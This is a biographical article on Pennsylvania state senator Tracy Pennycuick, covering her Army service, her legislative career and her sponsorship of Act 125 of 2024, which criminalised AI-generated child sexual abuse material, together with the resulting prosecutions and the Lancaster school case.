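# Tracy Pennycuick: from Army aviator to Pennsylvania state senator and author of AI-misuse laws

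## Army service and work before politics

Tracy Pennycuick is an American politician and retired Army lieutenant colonel. A Republican, she served in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives in 2021 and 2022 and then in the State Senate, where she represented the 24th District, which covers parts of Montgomery and Berks counties. As chair of the Senate's Communications and Technology Committee, she sponsored Act 125 of 2024, which extended Pennsylvania's sexual-image offenses to AI-generated material, and she later worked on other bills about the misuse of AI. On November 3, 2026, she lost her seat to the Democrat Chris Thomas. She was one of four sitting Republican senators who lost to Democrats that day, according to *New Pennsylvania lawmakers* (Cruz and Morgan, 2026). Her term ended on November 30, according to Ballotpedia's *Tracy Pennycuick*.

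### How the General Assembly works

Pennsylvania's legislature, the General Assembly, has a House of 203 members and a Senate of 50. Senators serve four-year terms with no term limits, according to *Pa. election 2026* (2026), a voter guide from WHYY, Philadelphia's public radio station. Any member of either chamber can introduce a bill, and the member who does is listed first on it and called its prime sponsor.

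Each new bill goes to a committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which bills it will consider. The Pennsylvania Veterinary Medical Association calls this power "tremendous" in *Legislative Process in Pennsylvania* and puts the number of bills at up to 5,000 in a two-year session. Most never get a vote, according to a guide to the committees in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and some pass one chamber but stall in the other.

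According to *Welcome to the Senate* (2022), from Senator Tartaglione's office, the governor can sign a bill that passes both chambers into law or veto it, and a two-thirds vote of each chamber overrides a veto. If the governor does nothing for ten calendar days while the General Assembly is in session, the bill becomes law anyway. After the final adjournment, the governor has 30 days to act on any remaining bills.

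Bills expire if lawmakers have not voted on them by the end of the two-year session, and a sponsor who still wants one passed has to reintroduce it in the next session. A bill that Pennycuick introduced in 2025 therefore had until the end of 2026, at the latest, to pass both chambers.

### From medic to helicopter pilot

Pennycuick enlisted in the Army as a combat medic in 1984, the year after she finished high school. After that first enlistment she moved to the reserves and studied at the University of Missouri in Columbia. In 1987 she graduated with a Bachelor of Science in business administration and received a commission as an officer in the aviation branch of the Army Reserve. The fullest public account of these years is *Tracy Pennycuick*, the Pennsylvania State Senate's biography of her.

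The Pennsylvania Manufacturers' Association's *Tracy Pennycuick* (2021) is based on an interview that year in which she explained why she chose the Army. Her father had bought her a helicopter ride when she was nine, and she was "hooked immediately". She said she joined the Army because no other service allowed women to fly at the time, though the Navy and the Air Force had both trained women as pilots since the 1970s. One of them was Brenda Robinson, the first Black woman to become a Navy pilot, who flew mail, passengers and cargo to aircraft carriers, according to a look back at the 1991 air war by The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. None of the services yet let women fly combat aircraft in combat, a restriction the Pentagon began to lift in 1993.

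Pennycuick went through the Initial Entry Rotary Wing course, the Army's basic helicopter training, and then became a platoon leader in a company of the 158th Aviation Regiment at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois. A platoon leader is a junior officer in charge of a small group of soldiers, which in an aviation unit usually means a few aircraft and their crews.

Her first war was the Gulf War, in which she served as an operations officer, the staff officer who plans and tracks a unit's missions. She took part in Desert Shield, the military buildup that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and in Desert Storm, the campaign that drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991.

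*Tracy P*, a page from a photo exhibit about veterans by the federal Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), gives a first-person account of that deployment. The page gives only a first name and an initial, but the dates of service, the retirement in 2010 and the job as Montgomery County's director of veterans affairs all match Pennycuick's. VA's *Living Stories*, a record of the same project's events, also lists "Pennycuick T" among the speakers in 2013 and 2014. The veteran in the exhibit recalls being a brand-new first lieutenant and the only woman among the officers. She says women were not allowed in combat, but her commander thought she was the right person for the job, and she went forward into Kuwait to fly support missions. She also recalls that people at Kuwait International Airport would send others to "the female American".

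Pennycuick holds the Bronze Star, a medal for heroism or for meritorious service in a combat zone. Her campaign said in 2026 that she earned it in Desert Storm. It is unclear whether she received it for heroism or for meritorious service, because her campaign, her Senate office and the legislature's biographies of her don't give the reason.

### Korea, the Apache plant and the staff posts

After the Gulf War she moved to the 146th Aviation Group in Kansas City, Missouri. The Senate's biography then lists several postings without dates. She taught classes as a platform instructor at the University of Arizona. In Korea she was headquarters commandant of a joint operations command, responsible for the headquarters' space, security and supplies. She also served there as an air attack planning officer at Seongnam, just outside Seoul.

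Back in Arizona, she was production safety officer at the Boeing plant in Mesa that builds the Longbow Apache attack helicopter. She then went to Huntsville, Alabama, as the S1, or personnel officer, of the 100th Training Brigade. The shorter profiles call this job "Brigade Human Resources Officer".

Most of Pennycuick's later posts were in the commands that equip the Army. She was an executive officer, usually a unit's second in command, and worked on future operations at Army Materiel Command, which supplies and maintains the Army's equipment. She then served as a staff officer with that command's forward organization, first in Baghdad and then at Bagram, the large American air base in Afghanistan. VA's exhibit dates the Iraq deployment to 2005 and the Afghanistan deployment to 2006.

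Pennycuick worked as Lean Six Sigma deployment director at the Army's Research, Development and Engineering Command between Bagram and the liaison post in Britain, according to her Senate biography. Lean Six Sigma is a management method, borrowed from manufacturing, for reducing waste and errors in a process. This is probably the job described in the shorter profiles as "Department of Defense Efficiency Expert".

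Accounts differ on what Pennycuick did in Iraq and Afghanistan. Her 2026 campaign biography describes her as a Black Hawk pilot who completed three combat tours, in Desert Storm, Iraq and Afghanistan. (The Black Hawk is the Army's standard helicopter for moving troops and supplies.) On a donation page from her campaign committee, Friends of Tracy Pennycuick, she writes more directly of "flying Black Hawks in Iraq and Afghanistan". The detailed career history her Senate office issued in October 2025 lists the two staff posts for those countries but does not mention flying there. The Senate's biography does not mention it either.

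The description is not just campaign language, since Senator Tracy Pennycuick's office (2023) used nearly the same wording in an official profile, which describes her service as a "Blackhawk pilot, including three combat tours". She could also have flown while holding a staff post. VA's exhibit describes three combat deployments and a pilot rated on both the Black Hawk and the older Huey, but it does not describe what she did on the two later deployments.

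### Liaison to the UK Ministry of Defence

From 2007 to 2010, Pennycuick was the American liaison to the British Ministry of Defence on improvised explosive devices (IEDs), the homemade bombs that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan planted in and beside roads. According to her office's career history, the post was part of the US Defense Department's Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO).

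In 2009, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, told a subcommittee that the department had set up JIEDDO in January 2006 because of the scale of the threat. JIEDDO's task was to lead and coordinate all the department's work against these bombs. Its obligations in fiscal year 2008 alone were $4.1 billion, according to its *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008).

JIEDDO divided the work into three parts. "Attack the network" meant finding the people who financed, supplied and built the bombs. In one 2008 case, a multinational investigation into the source of electronic components led to the detention of several members of an Iraqi firm, the Sea Sun Company, which JIEDDO described as a front for al Qaeda in Iraq. Bombs that used those components then became much less common. "Defeat the device" covered the means to detect bombs, disable them or limit their damage, such as robots, jammers and armor.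 "Train the force" prepared units for the threat before they deployed.

Pennycuick dealt with how to protect troops from the bombs and how to find and eliminate the network of people who made them, according to the Manufacturers' Association's summary of her account.

During Pennycuick's liaison years, the IED threat shifted from one war to the other. In Iraq, JIEDDO counted about a third as many IED incidents in September 2008 as in September 2007, and coalition casualties from them fell to 16 percent of the earlier level. JIEDDO attributed the decline partly to its own efforts and partly to the "surge" of American troops, stronger Iraqi forces, a cease-fire by the main Shia militia leader, and the Sunni groups that had turned against al Qaeda.

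In Afghanistan, by contrast, bomb incidents rose roughly 25 percent in fiscal 2008, to twice the 2006 number. Coalition casualties from the bombs nearly doubled between September 2007 and September 2008. Many of the devices were simple, often set off when a vehicle or soldier passed over a pressure plate under the road surface. GAO reported more than 800 incidents in Afghanistan in July 2009.

British troops also faced IEDs in the same war. At a press briefing in London on July 1, 2010, two senior British officers divided Britain's response into intelligence, training and equipment, categories close to JIEDDO's own (UK Ministry of Defence, *Countering Taliban IEDs with intelligence, training and equipment*, 2010).

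In this post, Pennycuick also regularly briefed members of Parliament and two successive prime ministers, Gordon Brown and David Cameron, according to the Manufacturers' Association. Cameron took office only in May 2010, so any briefing of him as prime minister must date from the last months of the posting. The association called her an "advisor to British Prime Ministers" in its headline, but the article describes only briefings. It is the only detailed account of them, and it is based on an interview that Pennycuick gave eleven years later as a state legislator.

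She called the job her first exposure to politics. She found debate in Parliament "a lot more done for theater" than in America, with members shouting at each other on the floor and then sitting together as friends in the members' restaurant. According to the association, the experience neither put her off politics nor made her want to go into it.

In 2008, she completed the Army's Command and General Staff College, which prepares mid-career officers for higher command and staff work. She retired as a lieutenant colonel in 2010. The 26 years of service cited in her biographies include active duty and time in the reserves. According to VA's exhibit, she had 18 assignments in that time, at nine places in the United States and in five foreign countries, more than the Senate's biography lists.

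### The aviation business

After the Army, Pennycuick ran a small aviation company. Sources differ on what it did, who founded it and when. Her office's 2025 career history and the Senate's biography say she started an aviation consulting business when she retired. Her 2026 campaign biography says she built a business in "the aviation services industry" after leaving the military, and an earlier version also says she started it. The Manufacturers' Association, however, reported in 2021 that she "now owns the aviation company her father started". Some accounts give a founding year of 2007, which would be three years before she retired.

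Sources also differ on what the company did. *Tracy Pennycuick*, an entry in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives' archive of past members, describes her as the proprietor of an "aviation import/export and manufacturing business" rather than a consulting firm. Some of these accounts may concern different companies, or different stages of the same one, but no source lays out the history.

The earlier campaign page and her office's 2023 profile both say that the company had a workforce of 17 and that Pennycuick learned there how hard government red tape and regulation can be on a small firm. The donation page calls her a "former small business owner", so she appears to have since given up the business.

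### Montgomery County's veterans office

Pennycuick also spent three years as director of veterans affairs for Montgomery County, a large suburban county outside Philadelphia. Staff at such offices across Pennsylvania help veterans and their dependents find out which benefits they qualify for and prepare the applications (Cholodofsky, 2018, *Unity's Zamosky elected president of Pennsylvania county veteran affairs offices*). Montgomery County's office dates from 1929, and the county renamed it the Office of Veteran Services in 2024, according to North Penn Now, a local news site.

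She took over the office one January, after retiring from active duty, and soon told the county commissioners that it was missing many of the people it was meant to serve, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *County says many veterans are missing out on benefits*. The county knew of 58,000 veterans, a figure Pennycuick called "skewed" because so many went uncounted. Thousands had no idea they could claim a pension or disability payments, and many did not know that a county agency would help them apply, so she sought to expand outreach.

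While in that job, she volunteered as a mentor in the county's Veterans Treatment Court, which steers veterans facing criminal charges toward treatment and supervision. She also spoke at events connected with VA's exhibit. At a state veterans' forum in Harrisburg in November 2014, she and the project's lead researcher, Gala True, used the stories of Iraq and Afghanistan veterans to introduce the audience to military culture. That year she also gave an online continuing medical education talk on what veterans of those wars wanted from their health care.

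Pennycuick completed a master's degree in public administration at Post University in Waterbury, Connecticut, in 2015. She continued to help veterans with their claims as a volunteer service officer and sat on the boards of several veterans' nonprofits. Her Senate office cited the county job as one of her qualifications in *Pennycuick Appointed to Southeastern Veterans' Center Advisory Council*, when she joined the advisory council of the state veterans' home in Chester County years later.

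## Election to the House and Senate, and committee posts

Pennycuick was working in the county veterans office when Marcy Toepel, a Republican state representative from Montgomery County, phoned her about running for office. "I wasn't that interested, but she insisted I was perfect for it," she told the Pennsylvania Manufacturers' Association. She eventually ran for Toepel's seat in the 147th House District.

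### The 2020 election

Pennycuick won the Republican primary on June 2, 2020, with 75.2 percent of the vote against Annamarie Scannapieco. She won the general election on November 3 with 21,437 votes (54.7 percent), ahead of Democrat Jill Dennin with 16,534 (42.2 percent) and Libertarian Jared Martin with 1,207 (3.1 percent), according to Ballotpedia.

Pennycuick pledged to serve no more than ten years, because she believed legislators who stay too long lose touch with their constituents. She also pledged to take no pension, and said she had already opted out of the system. She was defeated in 2026 after about six years in office, before reaching her ten-year limit.

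In December 2020, weeks after winning the seat, Pennycuick signed a letter asking Vice President Mike Pence to reject Pennsylvania's electoral votes, which Joe Biden had won. The letter accused state officials, the courts and some local election officials of violating the state's election law. The signers said they were prepared to appoint electors themselves if called upon. *Diamond Joins Lawmakers Asking Pence to Consider Election Irregularities in Pennsylvania* (2020), a House Republican release, lists her among 32 signers. Pence did not reject the votes, and Congress counted them for Biden.

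### The House term

Pennycuick's first committees were Commerce, Game and Fisheries, Urban Affairs, and Veterans Affairs and Emergency Preparedness, none of which deals mainly with technology. According to the Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Pennycuick Announces Committee Appointments* (2021), she was most enthusiastic about the veterans committee, where she expected to use her experience in the Army and the county office.

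During her House term she also received a four-year appointment to the Military Interstate Children's Compact Commission. The commission works on problems military children face when they change schools across state lines, such as enrollment and graduation requirements, according to *Pennycuick Appointed to Military Interstate Children's Compact Commission*, another House Republican release.

Her main veterans' measure was House Resolution 129, which proposed a task force on women veterans' health care. The task force was to study post-traumatic stress disorder, traumatic brain injury, military sexual trauma and substance abuse, and finish by June 30, 2023. In *Pennycuick Legislation to Address Women Veterans' Health Care in PA* (2022), Pennycuick argued that a "male-focused health care model" served these women poorly. She also said the state needed the study to apply for more federal money.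 Her figures for the number of women veterans in Pennsylvania ranged from nearly 45,000 in a 2021 memo to more than 71,000 in 2022.

The House unanimously adopted the resolution on May 24, 2022. As a concurrent resolution, it also needed the Senate's approval. The Senate sent it to a committee the same day, and the bill tracker Open States lists no later action (*HR 129*). After moving to the Senate, Pennycuick tried again with Senate Resolution 46, which needed only that chamber's vote. She sponsored it with Republican Frank Farry and Democrat Lisa Boscola. The Senate approved it unanimously on June 22, 2023, according to Boscola's office (2023). The task force was to make recommendations to the governor and the General Assembly.

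House Bill 1600, her other notable House bill, had less success. It would have required campaign consultants to register with the Department of State, as lobbyists already did. The definition in the House Republicans' *Pennycuick's Lobbying Reform Bill Advances* covers anyone a campaign pays for professional services to help elect a candidate, wherever they are based, although the Manufacturers' Association described the bill as being about out-of-state consultants.

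The bill was part of a package of 11 measures on lobbying. Another would have barred campaign consultants from also working as lobbyists, and a third would have required lobbyists to take ethics training every year. The House State Government Committee approved Pennycuick's bill in October 2021, but the full House never voted on it. The House tabled it on January 12, 2022, the last action recorded in Open States' *HB 1600*. Her Senate office later wrote that she had "pushed forward legislation that reforms our state lobbying practices", which is accurate only in that the bill got out of committee.

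On economic policy, Pennycuick took conventional Republican positions. She told the Manufacturers' Association that businesses and people needed "lower taxes, fewer regulations and less government intrusion" from lawmakers. She also criticized Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, for acting without the legislature, including by repeatedly extending his emergency declarations during the pandemic.

Pennycuick also opposed Governor Wolf's effort to bring Pennsylvania into the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in which a group of eastern states makes power plants pay for their carbon emissions. She considered that payment a tax, and argued that under the state constitution only the General Assembly could impose one. She added that three of Wolf's advisory panels had recommended against joining.

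### The 2022 Senate race

Bob Mensch, the Republican who had represented the 24th Senate District since 2009, decided to retire at the end of 2022. Pennycuick told the Delaware Valley Journal, a regional news site, that she was running for the seat "so there will be a continuity of services". Mensch endorsed her.

Her campaign focused on school and property taxes, which she said were costing older people their homes. She wanted small school districts to join larger ones so that the state's 500 districts would pay for fewer administrators. Although she called for lower taxes in general, she said higher sales and personal income taxes could make up for cuts to real estate taxes, provided that the money stayed local. She also supported educational choice. She said she tried to find a Democratic co-sponsor for her bills when possible.

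Pennycuick beat David Moyer in the Republican primary on May 17, 2022, with 70.1 percent of the vote. Moyer won the Berks County part of the district by 4,655 votes to 2,267, according to PoliticsPA's *Primary Election Results*. Pennycuick still won easily because more than three quarters of the Republican votes came from Montgomery County, where she lived and already held office.

Pennycuick again faced Democrat Jill Dennin, a former member of the Boyertown School Board (City & State PA, 2022). On November 8 Pennycuick received 62,893 votes (52.0 percent) to Dennin's 58,053 (48.0 percent), a margin of 4,840. Two years earlier, she had beaten Dennin by 4,903 votes in a House district with about a third as many voters.

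The 24th District was no longer safe for Republicans. Mensch had won about 60 percent of the vote in 2010 and 2014 but only 52.4 percent in 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania State Senate District 24*. Candidates for the seat raised about $3.3 million in 2022, including $2.7 million by Pennycuick, which was nearly three times the total raised in 2018.

A state commission had redrawn the district that February. Mensch's old district reached into Bucks County, but the new one covers only parts of Montgomery and Berks and has about 260,000 residents. The Montgomery County part extends from Pottstown in the west to North Wales in the east and includes Collegeville, Limerick and Skippack.

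### Committee posts in the Senate

Pennycuick took the oath as a senator on January 3, 2023. Three days later, Kim Ward, who leads the Senate as president pro tempore, appointed her to seven committees, according to the Pennsylvania Senate's *Legislative Journal* (2023). Committee posts last for a two-year session, and Pennycuick became a chair at the start of her first term.

She kept six of the seven posts in the next session, according to her office's *Pennycuick Reappointed Chair of Communications and Technology Committee in New Legislative Session*. Law and Justice replaced Consumer Protection and Professional Licensure as the seventh.

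| Committee | Role | Sessions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and Technology | Chair | 2023–24, 2025–26 | Internet access, state information technology, much AI legislation |
| Veterans Affairs and Emergency Preparedness | Vice chair | 2023–24, 2025–26 | Veterans, the military, fire and emergency services |
| Judiciary | Member | 2023–24, 2025–26 | Criminal justice |
| Appropriations | Member | 2023–24, 2025–26 | The state budget and the cost of bills |
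| Finance | Member | 2023–24, 2025–26 | Taxes, the treasury, state retirement boards |
| Aging and Youth | Member | 2023–24, 2025–26 | Services for older and younger residents |
| Consumer Protection and Professional Licensure | Member | 2023–24 | Utilities, consumer affairs, professional licenses |
| Law and Justice | Member | 2025–26 | Law enforcement and alcohol regulation |

Pennycuick also held a seat on the Ben Franklin Technology Development Authority, a state body that supports technology companies and university research through funding and programs. Its 21-member board oversees four regional centers, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Community and Economic Development. Her office listed the seat in her October 2025 profile but not in the January 2025 version, so she probably joined during that year.

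### What the chair of Communications and Technology controls

A chair's control of the committee's agenda matters because the full Senate cannot consider a bill until a committee has received it and sent it back. The state constitution requires this, and the *Rules of the Senate of Pennsylvania* (2013) repeats the requirement.

Under the same rules, the president pro tempore, not the chair, assigns each bill to a committee. The president pro tempore also appoints the chairs. When a bill comes to a vote, the chair has one vote, like every other member. The Communications and Technology Committee had 11 members in 2023, seven Republicans and four Democrats.

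The Pennsylvania Senate Democrats' *Communications & Technology 2025-2026* lists eight meetings, at which the committee considered 11 measures. Pennycuick sponsored most of them, five as the first-named sponsor and two as a co-sponsor.

The committee advanced ten of the 11 measures, nine of them unanimously. The tenth, a bill to repeal some of the rules for telephone companies, passed 6–5, with at least one Republican voting against it. The committee amended the remaining measure, a data center bill by Sen. Greg Rothman, in February 2026 but did not advance it.

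When Pennycuick took over the committee, itworked mainly on issues other than AI. In January 2023 she spoke of expanding broadband and 5G networks and protecting personal information, according to her office's *Pennycuick Tapped to Chair Senate Communications and Technology Committee* (2023). The committee approved a ban on TikTok on state-owned devices that March and held a joint hearing on the cybersecurity of local governments in January 2024, according to the Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Communications & Technology Committee* page. It also approved bills on consumer privacy and on protecting children on social media. Bills approved in committee often went no further, and in May 2025 the committee had to vote on a TikTok ban for state devices again.

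Her office also says she championed Act 33 of 2024, which gives data breach victims a free credit report and a year of credit monitoring.

By the second session, AI had become a large part of the committee's work, which included bills on AI companions, advertising made with AI, and apps that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Pennycuick could schedule these bills herself.

Bills that change criminal law generally go to the Judiciary Committee instead. Senate Bill 1213, which became Act 125, Pennycuick's best-known law, went there. She had influence as the bill's sponsor and a vote as one of the committee's 14 members, but Lisa Baker chaired the committee that session and controlled its schedule. Pennycuick also sat on Appropriations, which gave her another vote on AI bills sent there for a review of their cost.

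### Schools and veterans' education

On issues other than technology, Pennycuick often worked with Democrats. She and Lindsey Williams sponsored changes to two state programs, sometimes called the PA GI Bill, that help pay for the education of service members and their families. The Veterans Affairs and Emergency Preparedness Committee, where Pennycuick was vice chair, approved the changes unanimously on June 24, 2025 and sent them to the full Senate, according to the Pennsylvania Senate Democrats.

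In May 2024 Pennycuick and the Democrat Art Haywood announced Alyssa's Law, a bill to put silent panic alarms in every public school. The alarms would alert the police directly to speed up their response. The bill is named after Alyssa Alhadeff, a student killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, as Pennycuick's office explained in *Senators Tracy Pennycuick & Art Haywood introduce Alyssa's Law*.

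The proposal did not pass that year. Haywood and Pennycuick reintroduced it on April 2, 2025 as *Senate Bill No. 541* (2025), with Haywood as prime sponsor, and it went to the Education Committee. It was still in that committee a year later, according to *SB 541* on the bill tracker LegiList. In June 2026, the House Communications and Technology Committee advanced a separate bill on silent panic alarms, the Pennsylvania House Democrats reported.

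## Making AI-generated sexual images of children a crime

Before Act 125, Pennsylvania's law on intimate images applied only to people who shared a nude or sexual picture of a current or former partner to harass, annoy or alarm that person. It did not mention images made with AI. In *Protecting Our Children*, an October 2024 op-ed, Pennycuick called this a loophole. She wrote that a friend, a colleague or a stranger could take photos from someone's public profile, use AI to turn them into explicit images and post them online without breaking the law. She added that the state's child sexual abuse statutes did not explicitly cover deepfakes either.

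Part of this gap had nothing to do with AI, since the old offense did not apply to strangers or classmates at all.

### How Senate Bill 1213 passed

Pennycuick introduced Senate Bill 1213 on May 29, 2024. Her main partners were two Democrats, Jimmy Dillon and Lisa Boscola. Another 13 senators from both parties signed on.

The Judiciary Committee amended the bill six days later. Pennycuick had proposed making it a felony to spread a sexual deepfake of a minor with intent to harass. The committee reduced that to a misdemeanor and also lowered the grade for deepfakes of adults, so both matched the penalties for sharing real images. The marked-up text of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1213* (2024) shows that the committee also rewrote the definition of artificial intelligence.

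The Senate passed the bill unanimously on June 10 (Sen. Tracy Pennycuick's office, *Pennsylvania Senate Passes Legislation to Combat AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors*, 2024). The House amended and passed it in October. The final text includes an exception for AI developers that the June 4 version lacked. The Senate accepted the House's changes 49–0 on October 9 (Pennsylvania Senate, *Post Session Report*, 2024). Governor Josh Shapiro signed the bill on October 29, and it took effect on December 28.

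At least three states approved similar laws before Pennsylvania. Louisiana made sexual deepfakes of minors a crime in 2023, South Dakota extended its child pornography law to computer-generated images in early 2024, and California's governor signed a similar bill a month before Shapiro signed Pennsylvania's. NBC Philadelphia's *New Pa. bill cracks down on pornographic, AI-generated deepfakes of children* incorrectly calls Pennsylvania the first state to approve such a law, though it also mentions that several states already had laws against deepfake pornography.

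### What the act bans

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 125* (2024) added artificially generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to section 6312 of the Crimes Code, the state's law on the sexual abuse of children. The definition has two parts:

- The material appears to authentically depict a child under 18 in a prohibited sexual act, or a simulation of one, that did not happen in reality.
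- Its production depended substantially on technical means, such as AI or photo editing software, rather than on another person physically impersonating the child.

Nudity counts as a prohibited sexual act if the image depicts it for the sexual stimulation or gratification of anyone who might view it.

It is a felony to intentionally view such material or to knowingly possess or distribute it. The act added the new term only to the bans on viewing, possession and distribution, and left the section's separate offense of producing CSAM unchanged, although Pennycuick's office described the bill as a ban on using AI to generate the material. This may matter little in practice, because a person who knowingly makes such an image will normally also possess it.

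A separate offense, in section 3131, covers anyone who spreads a sexual deepfake of another person, adult or child, with intent to harass, annoy or alarm. It applies even if the two people were never partners. For real images, the section still covers only current and former partners.

The act also extended section 6321, a milder law on minors who share sexually explicit images of minors, to cover artificially generated images. The maximum penalties below come from the Pennsylvania House Committee on Appropriations' *Fiscal Note* on the bill.

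| Offense | Grade | Maximum sentence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing, possessing or distributing artificially generated CSAM (section 6312) | Third-degree felony | 7 years | $15,000 |
| The same offense at its higher grade | Second-degree felony | 10 years | $25,000 |
| Spreading a sexual deepfake of a minor to harass (section 3131) | First-degree misdemeanor | 5 years | $10,000 |
| Spreading a sexual deepfake of an adult to harass (section 3131) | Second-degree misdemeanor | 2 years | $5,000 |
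| Sharing of explicit images by minors (section 6321) | Summary offense to second-degree misdemeanor | 90 days to 2 years | $300 to $5,000 |

Sentencing enhancements can raise the penalties under section 6312.

Suppose a 19-year-old copies a 16-year-old girl's photo from social media, uses an app to make a fake nude of her, keeps the file and sends it to a group chat to humiliate her. Because the image looks authentic and an app generated it, it is artificially generated CSAM if the nudity is there for sexual gratification. In that case, the 19-year-old has committed felonies by keeping it and by sending it.

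A defense lawyer might persuade a court that the image was meant only as ridicule. Section 6312 would then not apply, but section 3131 would, because it covers any realistic fake nudity and the sender meant to harass. The offense would be a first-degree misdemeanor because the girl is 16. If she were 20, it would be a second-degree misdemeanor, and section 6312 would not apply at all. A member of the chat who opened the file without knowing what it was would have committed no crime, but one who knowingly kept a copy could face a felony charge.

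One new exception in the act covers minors who view or possess a nude image, real or artificial, of themselves alone. The other protects AI developers and their authorized employees and contractors. They must report artificially generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after learning that it exists. The exception does not mention developers who deliberately test whether a model can produce such material.

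### Images of children who do not exist

The act raises a free-speech question when an image depicts no real child. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that states could ban child pornography even when it was not legally obscene, largely because children are abused to make it. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that "appear to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones, because making them need not involve a child. The Court rejected the government's arguments that such images could encourage abusers and that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real.

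Act 125 uses similar wording. An image need only appear to "authentically depict a child". The act does not require the image to be obscene, and it does not expressly require the child to be a real person, although a defendant could argue that the phrase about impersonating "the child" implies one. The act is narrower than the federal ban in one way, because it leaves out films in which adults play teenagers. The justices in *Ashcroft* had been concerned that the federal ban would cover such films.

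The law is easier to defend constitutionally when it is applied to fake nudes of real children. The challengers in *Ashcroft* did not contest a separate federal ban on altered pictures of identifiable minors, and the Court said that those pictures affect the interests of real children. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions over such images, for example in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) and *United States v. Mecham* (2020).

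Congress responded to *Ashcroft* in 2003 with a law against obscene depictions of minors, whether or not the minors exist. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge under that law for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material. The judge let charges of producing and distributing such images proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal.

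Act 125 is therefore most open to challenge when someone privately keeps images of children who do not exist. Prosecutors could reply that the technology has changed since 2002. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Ashcroft* that the government might have a stronger case if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people for real images. Gabriella Glenning, an assistant district attorney in Montgomery County, told a Senate hearing in 2025 that investigators already needed substantial resources to work out which images were real (Pennsylvania Capital-Star, *Pennsylvania bill seeks to close 'loophole' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*). Her testimony does not show that prosecution has become impossible.

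### The first prosecutions

In April 2025, the state Attorney General's office filed its first charges under the new provisions, charging a York County man with 33 felony counts of possessing CSAM. Agents said they had found 29 artificially generated files on a phone and non-artificial images on the phone and a laptop (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday's Child Predator Unit Files its First A.I.-Involved Child Sexual Abuse*, 2025). Attorney General Dave Sunday credited Pennycuick and Boscola with a law that allowed felony charges "in AI cases that we previously could not prosecute".

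In the same announcement, Pennycuick said the law now made it illegal to share intimate images of children and adults without consent. The statute is narrower than that, because for images of adults prosecutors must also prove intent to harass, annoy or alarm.

In October 2025 a Pennsylvania man pleaded guilty to possessing AI-generated CSAM. He had taken photos of two girls he knew from social media and altered them to make the girls appear undressed. It was one of the state's first such convictions, according to the PA Family Support Alliance's *SB 1050* (2025), testimony from a nonprofit that trains people to report child abuse. The Attorney General's office has charged several people under the act, according to the state Office of School Climate and Well-Being's *Deep Fake Images and Sextortion*.

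### The Lancaster Country Day School case

The state's best-known case of AI-generated sexual images of children began at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Lancaster County. Two 14-year-old boys took photos of girls from social media and used an AI application to make the girls appear nude. They exchanged the results in a private chat on Discord, where investigators later found 347 images and videos.

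The pictures showed 60 people, all female. According to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, 48 were students at the school, 12 were acquaintances of students, and all but one of the 60 were under 18.

In November 2023 one of the boys sent an altered image to a different chat, apparently by mistake, and another student saw it. That month the school received an anonymous tip naming a student through Safe2Say, the state's tip line. The school did not tell the police or ChildLine, Pennsylvania's child abuse hotline. It received more information in May 2024 and filed a ChildLine report on June 4, but it still did not notify the police separately, and parents did so themselves.

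One mother learned of the images when she found her daughter crying at school. In The Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024), she said she felt that administrators had done "nothing to stop the continued abuse" after the first tip. The head of school and the board president left in November 2024.

The Senate passed the bill in June 2024, before the police investigation of this case became public that August, so the dates do not support the Family Support Alliance's testimony that lawmakers passed Act 125 in response to the case. By October, however, the case had become part of the argument for the bill. The district attorney had said that prosecutors could not file charges in some cases because the images did not involve actual children, according to *Legislation to Combat AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors in PA*, from Sen. Tracy Pennycuick's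 office. Pennycuick wrote in her op-ed that victims like the girls in Lancaster County would now be able to seek justice.

The charges, however, had to rest on the old version of the statutes, because a new criminal law cannot apply to earlier conduct. The boys' activity ended in May 2024, and District Attorney Heather Adams announced charges on December 5, more than three weeks before Pennycuick's law, Act 125, took effect. This suggests the gap was narrower than Pennycuick had described, at least for altered photos of real children.

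On March 12, 2026, the boys, by then 16, each admitted in juvenile court to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children for making the images, and to conspiracy and a misdemeanor, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). Two weeks later, the judge ordered each boy to serve six months of probation, complete 60 hours of community service and pay $12,000 toward the victims' counseling. The judge noted that neither had apologized in court, the office reported in *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* (2026).

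Victims and their parents filed a federal lawsuit against the school and unnamed AI companies on June 15, 2026. The school asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying it was not liable for the students' criminal acts, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1623* (2026).

### Closing the reporting gap

Adams filed no charges against the school's staff because she concluded that the law had not required them to report. Teachers and school officials are mandated reporters, but the legal definition of child abuse excluded most harm done by one child to another. They had to report certain offenses even when the offender was a child, and the crimes in this case were not among them. Adams urged lawmakers to change the law.

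Pennycuick introduced Senate Bill 1050 in October 2025 with two fellow Republicans, Scott Martin and Lisa Baker. The bill would require mandated reporters to call ChildLine or report online if they encountered CSAM, real or artificially generated, or had reasonable cause to suspect that it existed. The duty would apply even if a minor had made the material, according to *Senators Introduce Legislation to Address Rise of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from Pennycuick's office.

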